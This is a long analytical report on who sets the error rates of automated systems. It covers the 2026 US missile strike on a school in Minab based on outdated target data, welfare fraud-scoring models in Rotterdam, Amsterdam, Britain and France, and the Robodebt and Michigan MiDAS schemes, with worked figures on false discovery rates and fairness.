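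The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps the main American database of potential targets. Each site has a number and an agency responsible for updating its entry. For Minab, that agency was probably the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report.

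In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the target database, so the note never reached the people who develop targets. Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry.

Commanders had another chance to catch the mistake as they prepared the opening strikes. Three people told CNN that the commanders' databases contained warnings that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes anyway. Two of the three sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The alerts were part of the platform that staff used to develop targets, according to The New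 Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They marked the information as old but did not show that one of the buildings was a school.

Commanders can also ask for target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command requested it. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), people would normally have reviewed the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for a software comparison of old and new satellite pictures of the site. Nobody has established whether they did ask for one.

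Bloomberg published the fullest account of the internal inquiry in September, citing Pentagon officials with direct knowledge of it. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026) summarises that account for the Ukrainian magazine Focus. Maven combines data from more than 150 sources, and some Central Command staff expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence on its own. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. Nobody from the civilian-harm team had checked the site. One official who took part in the inquiry said they had been confident in their intelligence, and that Minab had shown they should never be too confident.

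Central Command calculated the coordinates from outdated DIA information, according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. The missiles struck at about 10.45 a.m. local time. Bombs had already fallen on Tehran, and teachers were phoning parents to collect their children, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Bloomberg's sources said that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and the ground beside it, though the Associated Press could not confirm the number. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under.

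### Why an accuracy figure would have missed the error

Air Force Times mentions the Minab school alongside the Pentagon's figure of about 60 per cent for Maven's accuracy at recognising objects. The software did not need to recognise anything at Minab, because the target was a fixed building at a known location. Even a perfect image-recognition program could have labelled it as a building and left the error in the database uncorrected.

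A test of the whole system could also have missed the mistake if the testers took their correct answers from the same database. Suppose the database lists 1,000 sites as military, but ten have since become schools or clinics. A program that reproduces the database perfectly would score 100 per cent on that test, yet it would be wrong about those ten sites, a false discovery rate of 1 per cent. At that invented rate, 13,000 strikes on separate sites would include 130 on the wrong ones. Raising the threshold would not remove these errors, because nothing would lead the program to score the outdated entries lower than the rest.

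Analysts can find such errors by checking a random sample of targets against fresh evidence, such as recent pictures and public maps. If they checked 300 of the 1,000 sites, they would have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten. A commander would then know roughly how much of the list was wrong and would have to decide whether that was tolerable. The Israeli check of several hundred names in Gaza was such a test, whatever its faults, but no report on the Iran campaign mentions one.

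Checks after a strike can also show how often targets are wrong. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that military mistakes "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. He thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision.

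### Old data, haste, missing staff or software?

The old data is the best-documented cause. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. He argues that AI probably would not have made this mistake, because a closer look at satellite pictures or a simple internet search would have revealed the school. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, groups the strike with the American attacks on an Afghan hospital in 2015 and on an aid worker's family in Kabul in 2021. The faults in the database are also much older than the current AI policy.

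But old data only partly explains why the missiles were fired. The military had long known that its records were unreliable. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of its target data was 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder. Officials who know that some entries are wrong still have to decide whether to check them before a strike, and haste can affect that decision.

The evidence for haste is weaker because it rests on anonymous sources. Still, CNN's account fits what three people familiar with vetting had told the Washington Post in March, that older targets may not have been rechecked because of the campaign's speed and scale. The United States chose when to start the war, so it could have allowed time for these checks. If comparing a site with recent pictures takes an analyst two hours, 50 analysts could recheck 1,000 sites in a 40-hour week. A week's delay might have made the attack less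 of a surprise, but it is hard to call the check infeasible, and the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders' hurry allowed a bad record to lead to an attack.

Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre until the cuts, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the centre's work on updating the lists of protected sites. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that in recent years American forces had used several intelligence sources and teams that advised on the civilian surroundings of a target. A full team would have had months to study the area around the Minab base once planning for the campaign began. It might still have missed the school, whose entry was already wrong when the centre opened in 2023 and stayed wrong until the cuts two years later. The cuts probably made the mistake more likely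 but were not enough to explain it.

There is less evidence that reliance on software caused the strike. Nobody has shown that Maven suggested the school as a target, and a former senior defence official told the Washington Post he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a list. However, the staff who expected Maven to flag old data left a gap in the checks, because its supplier did not consider that its job. Lewis said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

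Hegseth's January strategy is harder to connect to Minab. He issued it only seven weeks before the strike, its 30-day deadline applies to adopting new models, and there is no report that the Barrier Removal Board waived a check on targets. The case that the drive for speed weakened checks in Iran therefore depends mainly on the staff cuts and on reports that commanders bypassed the warnings.

### Nine months without a published report

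| Date in 2026 | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First week of March | The first two stages of the military's damage assessment indicate that the United States hit the school | Cohen |
| March | The Pentagon announces an investigation by a general from outside Central Command | Cohen |
| March | More than 120 Democrats in Congress write to Hegseth about the use of AI in the strikes | Albergotti |
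| April | The general submits findings to Central Command | Cohen |
| Early July | The Pentagon has still not ordered the third stage of the damage assessment | Cohen |
| 26 November | The findings remain unpublished | O'Connor |

In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources called the absence of this review unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike. They said leaders feared a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted President Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. An American official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and had to be separate from any agency involved in the strike. That requirement is a reasonable ground for excluding the DIA, which had supplied the outdated information, but it does not explain why Central Command restricted what investigators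 learned to a handful of officers, when commanders still ordering strikes could have used it to avoid another mistake.

Congress has mostly asked why nobody corrected the record and when the findings will appear. At a hearing in May, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, asked Cooper why the United States had not accepted responsibility, according to Common Dreams. On 13 July members of Congress publicly demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). About two dozen Democratic senators wrote that nothing justified withholding an unclassified account. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, also told the Associated Press that Congress had not received enough information and that he expected a full report.

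Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the most specific questions in a letter to Hegseth on 24 July, with answers due by 14 August. He asked what procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, what review follows, and why the school stayed on the list for years after an analyst had raised concerns. He also asked who still had to approve the report and by what criteria. He did not ask how many other targets had outdated entries, which would show whether Minab was an isolated mistake.

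Trump said in June that he did not think American forces were responsible for the Minab strike. In July he accepted that old intelligence or a mistake might have led to it, but doubted that any report could be conclusive. Hegseth promised to release the findings "when the appropriate time is right". The Pentagon had taken less than a month to accept responsibility for the 2021 Kabul strike and explain what happened. More than three weeks after the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, it had neither changed its position on Minab nor released the findings.

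## Who decides how many benefit claimants are wrongly flagged for fraud?

Benefit agencies mostly decide how many claimants to investigate, and the number of innocent people among them follows from that decision. Outsiders know more about benefit fraud detection than about military targeting, because Rotterdam gave journalists its fraud model and Amsterdam ran the journalists' tests on its own data. Auditors, campaigners and members of Parliament have also pressed the British government to publish some of its results.

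### How a ranked list becomes an investigation

Developers train a fraud model on claims that investigators have already checked. They give it facts about each claimant, such as age and household, and the investigators' findings, and it learns which combinations of facts most often accompanied a problem. It then scores current claimants. The agency can investigate everyone above a fixed score or, under a capacity rule like Philadelphia's, start with the highest scores and continue until its investigators run out of time.

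Britain's mass review of Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, shows how staffing determines the number of people checked, although the review did not depend on a machine-learning score. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) began the review in February 2022 with seven people. By April 2024, 3,100 of its own staff were working on it, and a contractor later added about 2,600. By March 2025 they had reviewed 1.15 million claims, according to *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament.

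The department expected 76 per cent of the reviewed claims to be correct. In 2024-25, 80 per cent were. The share was lower in a random sample of claims, at 76 per cent, but the sample counts any error of 10 pence or more, while reviewers look for large errors. The department measures its success mainly by the money saved, which it expects to reach £13.6 billion by March 2030. It also aims to cut overpayments to 2.8 per cent of welfare spending by 2028-29, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). Both goals give it a reason to check more claims, and neither limits how many correct claims it may review.

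### Rotterdam's thousand highest scores

From 2017 to 2021 Rotterdam scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with a model that the consulting company Accenture helped build. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* how the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its code. The city refused to release the training data and sent a file of summary charts instead, but the file's code accidentally included the underlying records, without names. Lighthouse Reports published its findings with the magazine WIRED.

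The model used 315 facts about each person, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' comments on appearance. It ran them through 500 small decision trees, each correcting the mistakes of the ones before it, to produce a score between 0 and 1. Braun and colleagues write that the city referred the highest-scoring 10 per cent for investigation. They also write that it investigated about 1,000 people a year on average, which is nearer 3 per cent. The number investigated changed from year to year, as it would if it depended on how many cases investigators could handle. Their account doesn't name any official as having chosen that number.

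Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model only 50 per cent better than picking people at random. When the city picked recipients at random, investigators found a breach of the rules in about 21 per cent of cases. These figures imply that about 315 of every 1,000 people the model flagged had broken a rule and 685 had not. Random selection would have led to investigations of 790 innocent people, 105 more than the model. The 685 is an estimate from two averages, not a count of closed cases. It also understates how many people the model wrongly flagged for fraud, because a breach could be any unreported change in a claimant's finances or living situation, including an honest mistake.

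Rotterdam had written code to test whether the model flagged some groups more than others, but told the journalists it had not used it. The journalists ran their own tests by changing one characteristic at a time and recalculating the scores. When they recorded everyone as having poor Dutch, the model put 2.2 times as many people in the high-risk group as when they recorded everyone as having good Dutch. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man. The tests could not show whether the model was wrong about these groups more often, because the city withheld the results of individual investigations.

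Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021. According to a WIRED article republished by the Pulitzer Center, auditors had found that people could not find out whether the model had flagged them and that some of its data could produce biased results. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had changed the model's variables four times before giving up. It acknowledged that the language variables were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background and said it was designing a replacement.

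### Amsterdam's attempt to do better

Amsterdam began designing its own model in 2019, the year a national scandal over childcare benefits broke. The Dutch tax authority had used a risk model to help choose which parents to check, and the country's data protection regulator criticised it for taking account of whether a parent was Dutch. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center, reports that the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants, and the accusations pushed many families into debt. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Braun and colleagues point out that it remains unclear how much of the damage the model caused, because officials decided what to do with the parents it selected.

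Amsterdam's Smart Check model screened new welfare applications instead of existing recipients. Caseworkers were already sending suspicious applications to investigators, who found no wrongdoing in more than half of them. The city hoped the model would flag fewer people and be right more often. The model used 15 characteristics, none of them sex, nationality or age, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives that threshold but does not record who chose it.

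City officials openly made one choice about errors, which was how to compare them between groups. The table shows how the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of innocent applicants wrongly flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
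| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants fared worse on the last. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on efficiency. The developers then retrained the model, giving less weight to past cases of errors by non-Western applicants and more to cases of errors by Western applicants. In tests, this removed most of the gap between the two groups.

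The figures in the table come from data in which about half the applications merited investigation. Amsterdam's caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of applications. If only 7 per cent of Dutch applicants merited investigation and the model kept the same error rates, 89 per cent of its flags on them would be wrong, rather than 40 per cent. A threshold that looks reasonable when tested on past investigations can therefore be much too low for ordinary applicants.

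This apparently happened when the city tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. The bias was harder to fix because it had reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others.

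In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the elected official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. His staff had wanted about another year to improve the model. In March 2022 an advisory council that included benefit recipients had called for an end to the project, arguing that it was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start and had no vote on it. The project had cost roughly €535,000.

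Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers. According to the city's analysis, they also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the reporters that going back was also a decision, and that the old process has biases too.

### The British model for Universal Credit advances

New Universal Credit claimants normally wait about five weeks for their first payment. Those who cannot wait may ask for an advance, which they later repay. Since May 2022 DWP has used a model to score these requests. If a request scores above a threshold, the department pauses the payment until a caseworker has reviewed the request.

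DWP's public record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, names the head of the department's Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service as responsible for the model, but names no one as responsible for the threshold. The department cites freedom of information law for withholding the model's design and the scale of its use. Without the number of referrals, outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold reflects the error rate the department will tolerate or the number of cases its caseworkers can handle.

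The department tested the model for fairness in early 2024 but declined to publish the results. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that campaigners at the Public Law Project obtained an internal analysis showing statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee then concluded that the department had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning, and the department promised to publish its bias analysis (Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* quotes the committee).

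The assessment that followed, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compares different groups by how often the model flagged them and how often caseworkers then refused them the advance. A figure of 2 means twice as often as in the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Flagged | Flags that caseworkers upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
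| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |

The model plainly flagged too many people aged 55 to 65. It flagged them almost three times as often, although its flags on them were much less likely to be right. Whether it treated foreign nationals fairly is open to dispute because the answer depends on the measure. Flags on foreign nationals were about as likely to be right as flags on Britons, so the two groups had similar false discovery rates, but foreign nationals were at least 2.27 times as likely to be wrongly flagged, which is the measure Amsterdam chose. The National Audit Office describes both groups as over-referred. The department said it would retrain the model but had "minimal concerns" about discrimination.

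The table omits sex, race and disability because too few of the flagged claimants had answered the department's optional equality questions. The department analyses a characteristic only if it has data on at least 70 per cent of the people concerned.

The table also gives only ratios, not the share of flags that were wrong. In July 2025 the minister Andrew Western was asked whether the department collected data on false positives, and he referred to the same assessment (Western (2025), in *Social Security Benefits*). According to the assessment, a flagged request was 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as one in a control sample. If 1 per cent of all requests were fraudulent, 97 per cent of the flags would be wrong. The department's highest estimate is that fraud and error accounted for £60 million of the £800 million it advanced in 2024-25, or 7.5 per cent. If the same share of requests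 was fraudulent, 78 per cent of the flags would still be wrong.

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens in Britain, closed its inquiry into the model in August 2026. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that the IMA was satisfied, based on classified information, that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. This finding does not explain the disparity, because other facts about a claim can act as proxies for nationality, as language did in Rotterdam. In July 2026 the department sent the Public Accounts Committee a further assessment, this time of the model's effectiveness, and the committee published it in September.

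### The French score

France's family benefits agency, the CNAF, has used software to score claimants since about 2010. About half the French population lives in a household that receives the agency's benefits. The software rates households from 0 to 1, and a higher score makes an inspection more likely. In November 2023 La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, published the code of two older versions. The code showed that a low income, unemployment, living in a poor district, or working while receiving a disability allowance could raise a score.

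An innocent explanation for some of this is that people whose benefits depend on a changing income must file declarations more often, which gives them more chances to make a mistake. But this would need testing, and the agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. The published code shows which facts raise a score but not how far down the list inspectors go, so it can't be used to work out how many innocent households they visit.

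In October 2024 a group of 15 organisations, including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring. They argued that it discriminates against poorer and disabled people and breaches data protection law. The case was still in progress in June 2025, according to the Pulitzer Center. Because the case concerns whether the agency may score people this way at all, the court could rule for either side without deciding what share of inspections may fall on people who have done nothing wrong.

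### Why agencies need to investigate some people at random

All these agencies face the problem of selective labels, because they learn whether a claimant broke a rule only if they investigate that person. Rotterdam's training data made the problem worse, because many of the people in it had come to investigators' attention through anonymous tips or campaigns aimed at particular groups. As a result, about half the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with 21 per cent of those the city checked at random. If officials had concentrated on young men in one district, the data would have included many young male offenders from that district and few offenders from elsewhere.

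The data can also contain too few examples of a group. Rotterdam's data had 52 people under 27, while a representative set would have had about 880. Age was still the most important factor in the score, and being young raised the score.

An agency can find its true error rate by also investigating a random sample of claimants, whatever their scores. Of the 1,000 people Rotterdam's model flagged in a year, 315 had broken a rule and 685 had not. Without a random sample, the city would have known only those results. If, as the sample suggested, 21 per cent of the city's 30,000 recipients had broken a rule, the model found 5 per cent of the 6,300 rule-breakers and wrongly flagged 2.9 per cent of the 23,700 people who had done nothing wrong.

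The sample has to be large if fraud is rare. With 500 people and a true rate of 21 per cent, an estimate will usually be within about 4 percentage points of the true rate. If the true rate is 3 per cent, a sample of that size will include only about 15 cases of fraud, too few to say much about any one group. Random checks also burden people with an investigation when there is no reason to suspect them, though a sample of a few hundred limits how many are affected.

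Rotterdam drew a random sample until 2021, but mixed the results with those from the tips and campaigns in the training data, which made the sample much less useful for the model. Amsterdam had investigators recheck the applications that Smart Check flagged in its first test, with no consequences for the applicants. The city relied on caseworkers' judgement for the applications that Smart Check passed, so it could not count errors that both Smart Check and the caseworkers missed. The CNAF checks several thousand randomly chosen files a year to estimate how much it loses to fraud and error.

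DWP sends caseworkers some advance requests that its model scored as low risk, mixed with high-risk ones, without telling them which are which. This is a good design, since a caseworker who knew the score might look harder for fraud. However, the department says it makes its control sample by combining the two kinds "in equal proportions". If that means half and half, high-risk requests could be at most twice as likely to be fraudulent as the sample, even if no low-risk request was fraudulent. The 2.9 figure exceeds that limit, so either analysts adjusted the figures or the phrase means something else.

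The department's most senior official told MPs that it also has no formal programme of random checks to measure how many advance requests are fraudulent, and that it infers the level from its wider fraud statistics (Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). The department does measure errors in its main benefits each year by random sampling.

Random selection cannot correct the investigators' own mistakes. Amsterdam admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. In Britain, the DWP counts a flag as correct if a caseworker refuses the advance, so wrongly turning down an honest claimant makes the model look more accurate.

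### Is being investigated a penalty?

The agencies' main defence is that a flag only leads to a check. DWP says a person makes every decision, a refused claimant can ask for an advance again, and the model does not delay the Universal Credit claim itself. Flagged requests that caseworkers approved had a median delay of one day. Before DWP adopted such controls, it required every claimant to attend an appointment to get an advance, so a model that picks out some requests may spare many people a check.

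The median delay of one day is short, but it doesn't show how long the longest delays were. It also leaves out honest people whom caseworkers wrongly refused. The National Audit Office adds that flagged claimants have to find and supply extra evidence, a burden that falls disproportionately on the groups the model over-refers.

The delay figure does not cover suspensions of Universal Credit itself either. The IMA had received reports that some groups were more likely to have their benefit suspended as a result of machine learning. It accepted the department's assurances, but its published decision does not include how many people lost payments or for how long. There is therefore too little evidence on suspended payments to confirm the reports or to show that being flagged is harmless.

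The defence is weaker in the Netherlands, where an investigation can be far more intrusive. Investigators in both Dutch cities could demand bank statements and visit people at home. In Rotterdam, they reportedly looked through laundry and counted toothbrushes to find out who lived there. Small errors led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands or the loss of the benefit. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to Amsterdam, told the reporters that when an investigation finds nothing, the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

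The other defence is that fraud is expensive. DWP lost an estimated £6.8 billion to it in 2025-26, according to the National Audit Office. But the advances model saved an estimated £4.4 million in three years, or about £1.5 million a year, and the department cannot say what the model cost to develop and run. Schofield argued that the department's controls as a whole had prevented much more. Auditors had counted about 100,000 fraudulent advances, worth £100 million to £150 million, in the 18 months before the department tightened its controls. These figures support having controls, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from the model.

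The financial case for the mass review of Universal Credit is stronger. By March 2025 the review had saved an estimated £581 million and the government had given it £447 million, leaving a gain of £134 million. In 2024-25, 80 per cent of reviewed claims were correct. If that rate held for all 1.15 million reviews, about 920,000 found nothing wrong, and the gain was about £146 for each of them. If the time, worry and late payments caused by a needless review amounted to more than £146 of harm on average, the programme would so far have done more harm than good. The balance will improve if savings grow as the department expects, but the department has published no estimate of the harm to claimants from needless reviews.

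## What happened when benefits were stopped or debts raised without a tested error rate?

Australia, Michigan and Britain each ran a scheme in which a formula or a data match led almost directly to a debt, a fraud penalty or a suspended payment. These schemes mostly used simple automation rather than machine learning. They are still relevant to who sets error rates, because a fixed rule also flags people wrongly, and someone has to choose the rule. The British scheme, for example, flagged parents whose travel records suggested an absence of 12 weeks or more. Unlike risk scores that only select claimants for investigation, these schemes took or demanded money before anyone had established that the claimant owed it.

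### How averaging invents a debt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used tax records to look for people it had overpaid in benefits, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Each fortnight's benefit depended on the recipient's earnings in that fortnight, which they had to report. The tax records gave only annual totals, so the department converted them to fortnightly averages, as Information Age's *Shameful robodebt findings laid bare* explains.

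Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. A man earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses his job, and correctly claims $600 in each of the remaining 13 fortnights. His income for the year is $26,000, or an average of $1,000 a fortnight. At that income, the benefit would be 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200), or $200 a fortnight. Using the average therefore produces a false overpayment of $400 for each of the 13 fortnights and a total debt of $5,200, although he owes nothing.

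| Invented claimant | Real overpayment | Debt according to averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims only in the other half | $0 | $5,200 |
| Claims all year, earns $2,000 every other fortnight and reports it | $0 | $2,600 |
| Claims all year, earns $1,000 every fortnight and reports nothing | $10,400 | $10,400 |
| Claims all year, earns $400 every other fortnight and reports nothing | $1,300 | $0 |

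Income averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, and it can miss real overpayments as well as produce false ones. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who reported to the Royal Commission on the scheme, notes that many benefit recipients do not work standard full-time hours. Averaging is especially likely to give wrong results for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

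### Robodebt without the payroll check

Before Robodebt, staff followed up about 20,000 discrepancies a year and could ask employers for payroll records. At its peak in 2016, the automated Robodebt system sent about 20,000 letters a week. Recipients had to disprove the discrepancy themselves, sometimes with payslips from 2010-11. If they did not reply, the department could calculate the debt from their averaged income.

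The government wanted Robodebt to save money. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* records that the scheme was a 2015 budget measure that began as a pilot and grew in later budgets. In the first budget, the government expected it to save about A$1.7 billion over five years.

In November 2014, before the scheme launched, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, received legal advice that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to the Department of Human Services at the time, according to the Australian legal magazine LSJ. The commission also found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled about whether the scheme needed new legislation. Morrison rejected that finding.

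The Department of Human Services could have measured the error rate during the 2015 pilot. It had old cases in which staff had used payroll records to establish what people earned each fortnight. Running the averaging formula on those cases would have shown how often it produced a false debt. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked whether the department had modelled how many debts were likely to be too high, and the department said it had not. No single official is known to have decided against such a test.

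Appeal decisions were another warning to the department. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes numerous tribunal decisions that rejected income averaging. The department did not appeal, so the decisions remained unpublished and each bound it only in the individual case. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, notes that the government continued the scheme for three years after heavy public criticism in 2016.

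In November 2019, facing defeat in court, the government finally announced that it would no longer raise debts solely by averaging. Days later it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt of about A$2,750 against Deanna Amato, a local government worker, was unlawful.

Stuart Robert, the last minister responsible for the scheme, had publicly defended the accuracy of the debts. The Royal Commission found that he cited statistics "which he knew could not be right", according to the Goulburn Post. Robert replied that he had worked hard to obtain the legal advice and close the scheme.

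Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people. The debts were unlawful because averaging alone could not prove them, though some of the people had probably been overpaid. It remains unclear what share of the debts were for the wrong amount.

### Repayment and responsibility in Australia

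The government had collected about A$751 million of these debts. It agreed to repay the money and cancel the unpaid debts. In 2021 a court approved a class action settlement that added A$112 million, including legal costs. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, subject to court approval.

In July 2023, the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The Commission's witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In a sealed chapter, it referred individuals for possible civil or criminal action. It also recommended a body with power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*.

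In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct. They included two former heads of the Department of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon. Both had already left the public service, so the Public Service Commission could not discipline them. Leon's case shows how hard it is to hold one person responsible, since she had told the Royal Commission that Robert at first dismissed her calls to end the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission declined to investigate six people referred by the Royal Commission. It reversed that decision in February 2025, after its inspector criticised how it had handled the referrals.

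### How Michigan's software found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency also averaged income, but its software went further and decided that claimants had lied. The agency began using the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) on new claims in October 2013. A state lawyer disclosed at a hearing that the agency also used it to reassess claims from the previous six years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*.

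Employers in Michigan report wages by the quarter. If a woman earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven, averaging her wages over all 13 weeks would put them at $600 a week. She would appear to have hidden that income while claiming benefits.

Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* says that the agency had not released details of the algorithm. Lawsuits allege that it accepted employers' word that workers had resigned, which would disqualify them from benefits, when they had been laid off. Claimants also allege that the system sent them online questionnaires and treated failure to answer within ten days as grounds for a fraud finding. Some never saw the questions because they had stopped using their online accounts.

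The penalty was four times the disputed benefit, on top of repayment, so a supposed overpayment of $2,000 became a bill for $10,000 plus interest. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds. People had 30 days to contest a finding, but Michigan's Auditor General found that many were never notified, Michigan Public (2016) reported.

### Ninety-three per cent of which cases?

The agency's best-known error rate comes from a review it carried out with the US Department of Labor. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), the system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. The state reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 per cent. The software had decided these cases automatically, so the figure does not apply to all of the agency's work in those years.

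| Cases | Number reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review, announced in December 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Second review, progress by May 2017 | 14,454 of 28,000 | 47.5% |
| Final count, cases the software decided alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final count, cases with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

On the final count, about 70 per cent of all findings were wrong. These figures are false discovery rates, so they don't measure how much real fraud the software missed.

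A reversed finding also does not prove that the claimant was honest. The State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72 per cent of the reversals in the second review to averaging quarterly wages, a practice the Department of Labor had disallowed. The agency reversed such cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often did not cooperate. Some people who had hidden earnings may therefore have had their findings reversed, but the agency had imposed a fourfold penalty on everyone in these cases without the evidence to support it.

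Besides the fault in averaging, a failure in importing data often left the software without all the information it needed, according to records obtained by the Detroit Free Press and cited in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. The system ran for almost two years without active human oversight.

The agency could have tested MiDAS before launch on claims its investigators had already decided, and sampled the new findings once appeals began to rise. The Auditor General found that only 8 per cent of appealed fraud findings were upheld. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so the error rate across all findings was lower than this result suggests, but it was reason enough to check a random sample. The agency's leaders did not act on the problem in time. Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated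 mess* (2015) describes officials still praising the savings in August 2015, the month the agency stopped issuing fraud findings automatically. The agency's penalty fund had grown from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year.

Lawyers for the unemployed exposed the problem. One of them, Steve Gray, later became the agency's director, according to BridgeDetroit. Pressure from federal officials, including Congressman Sander Levin, led to the review.

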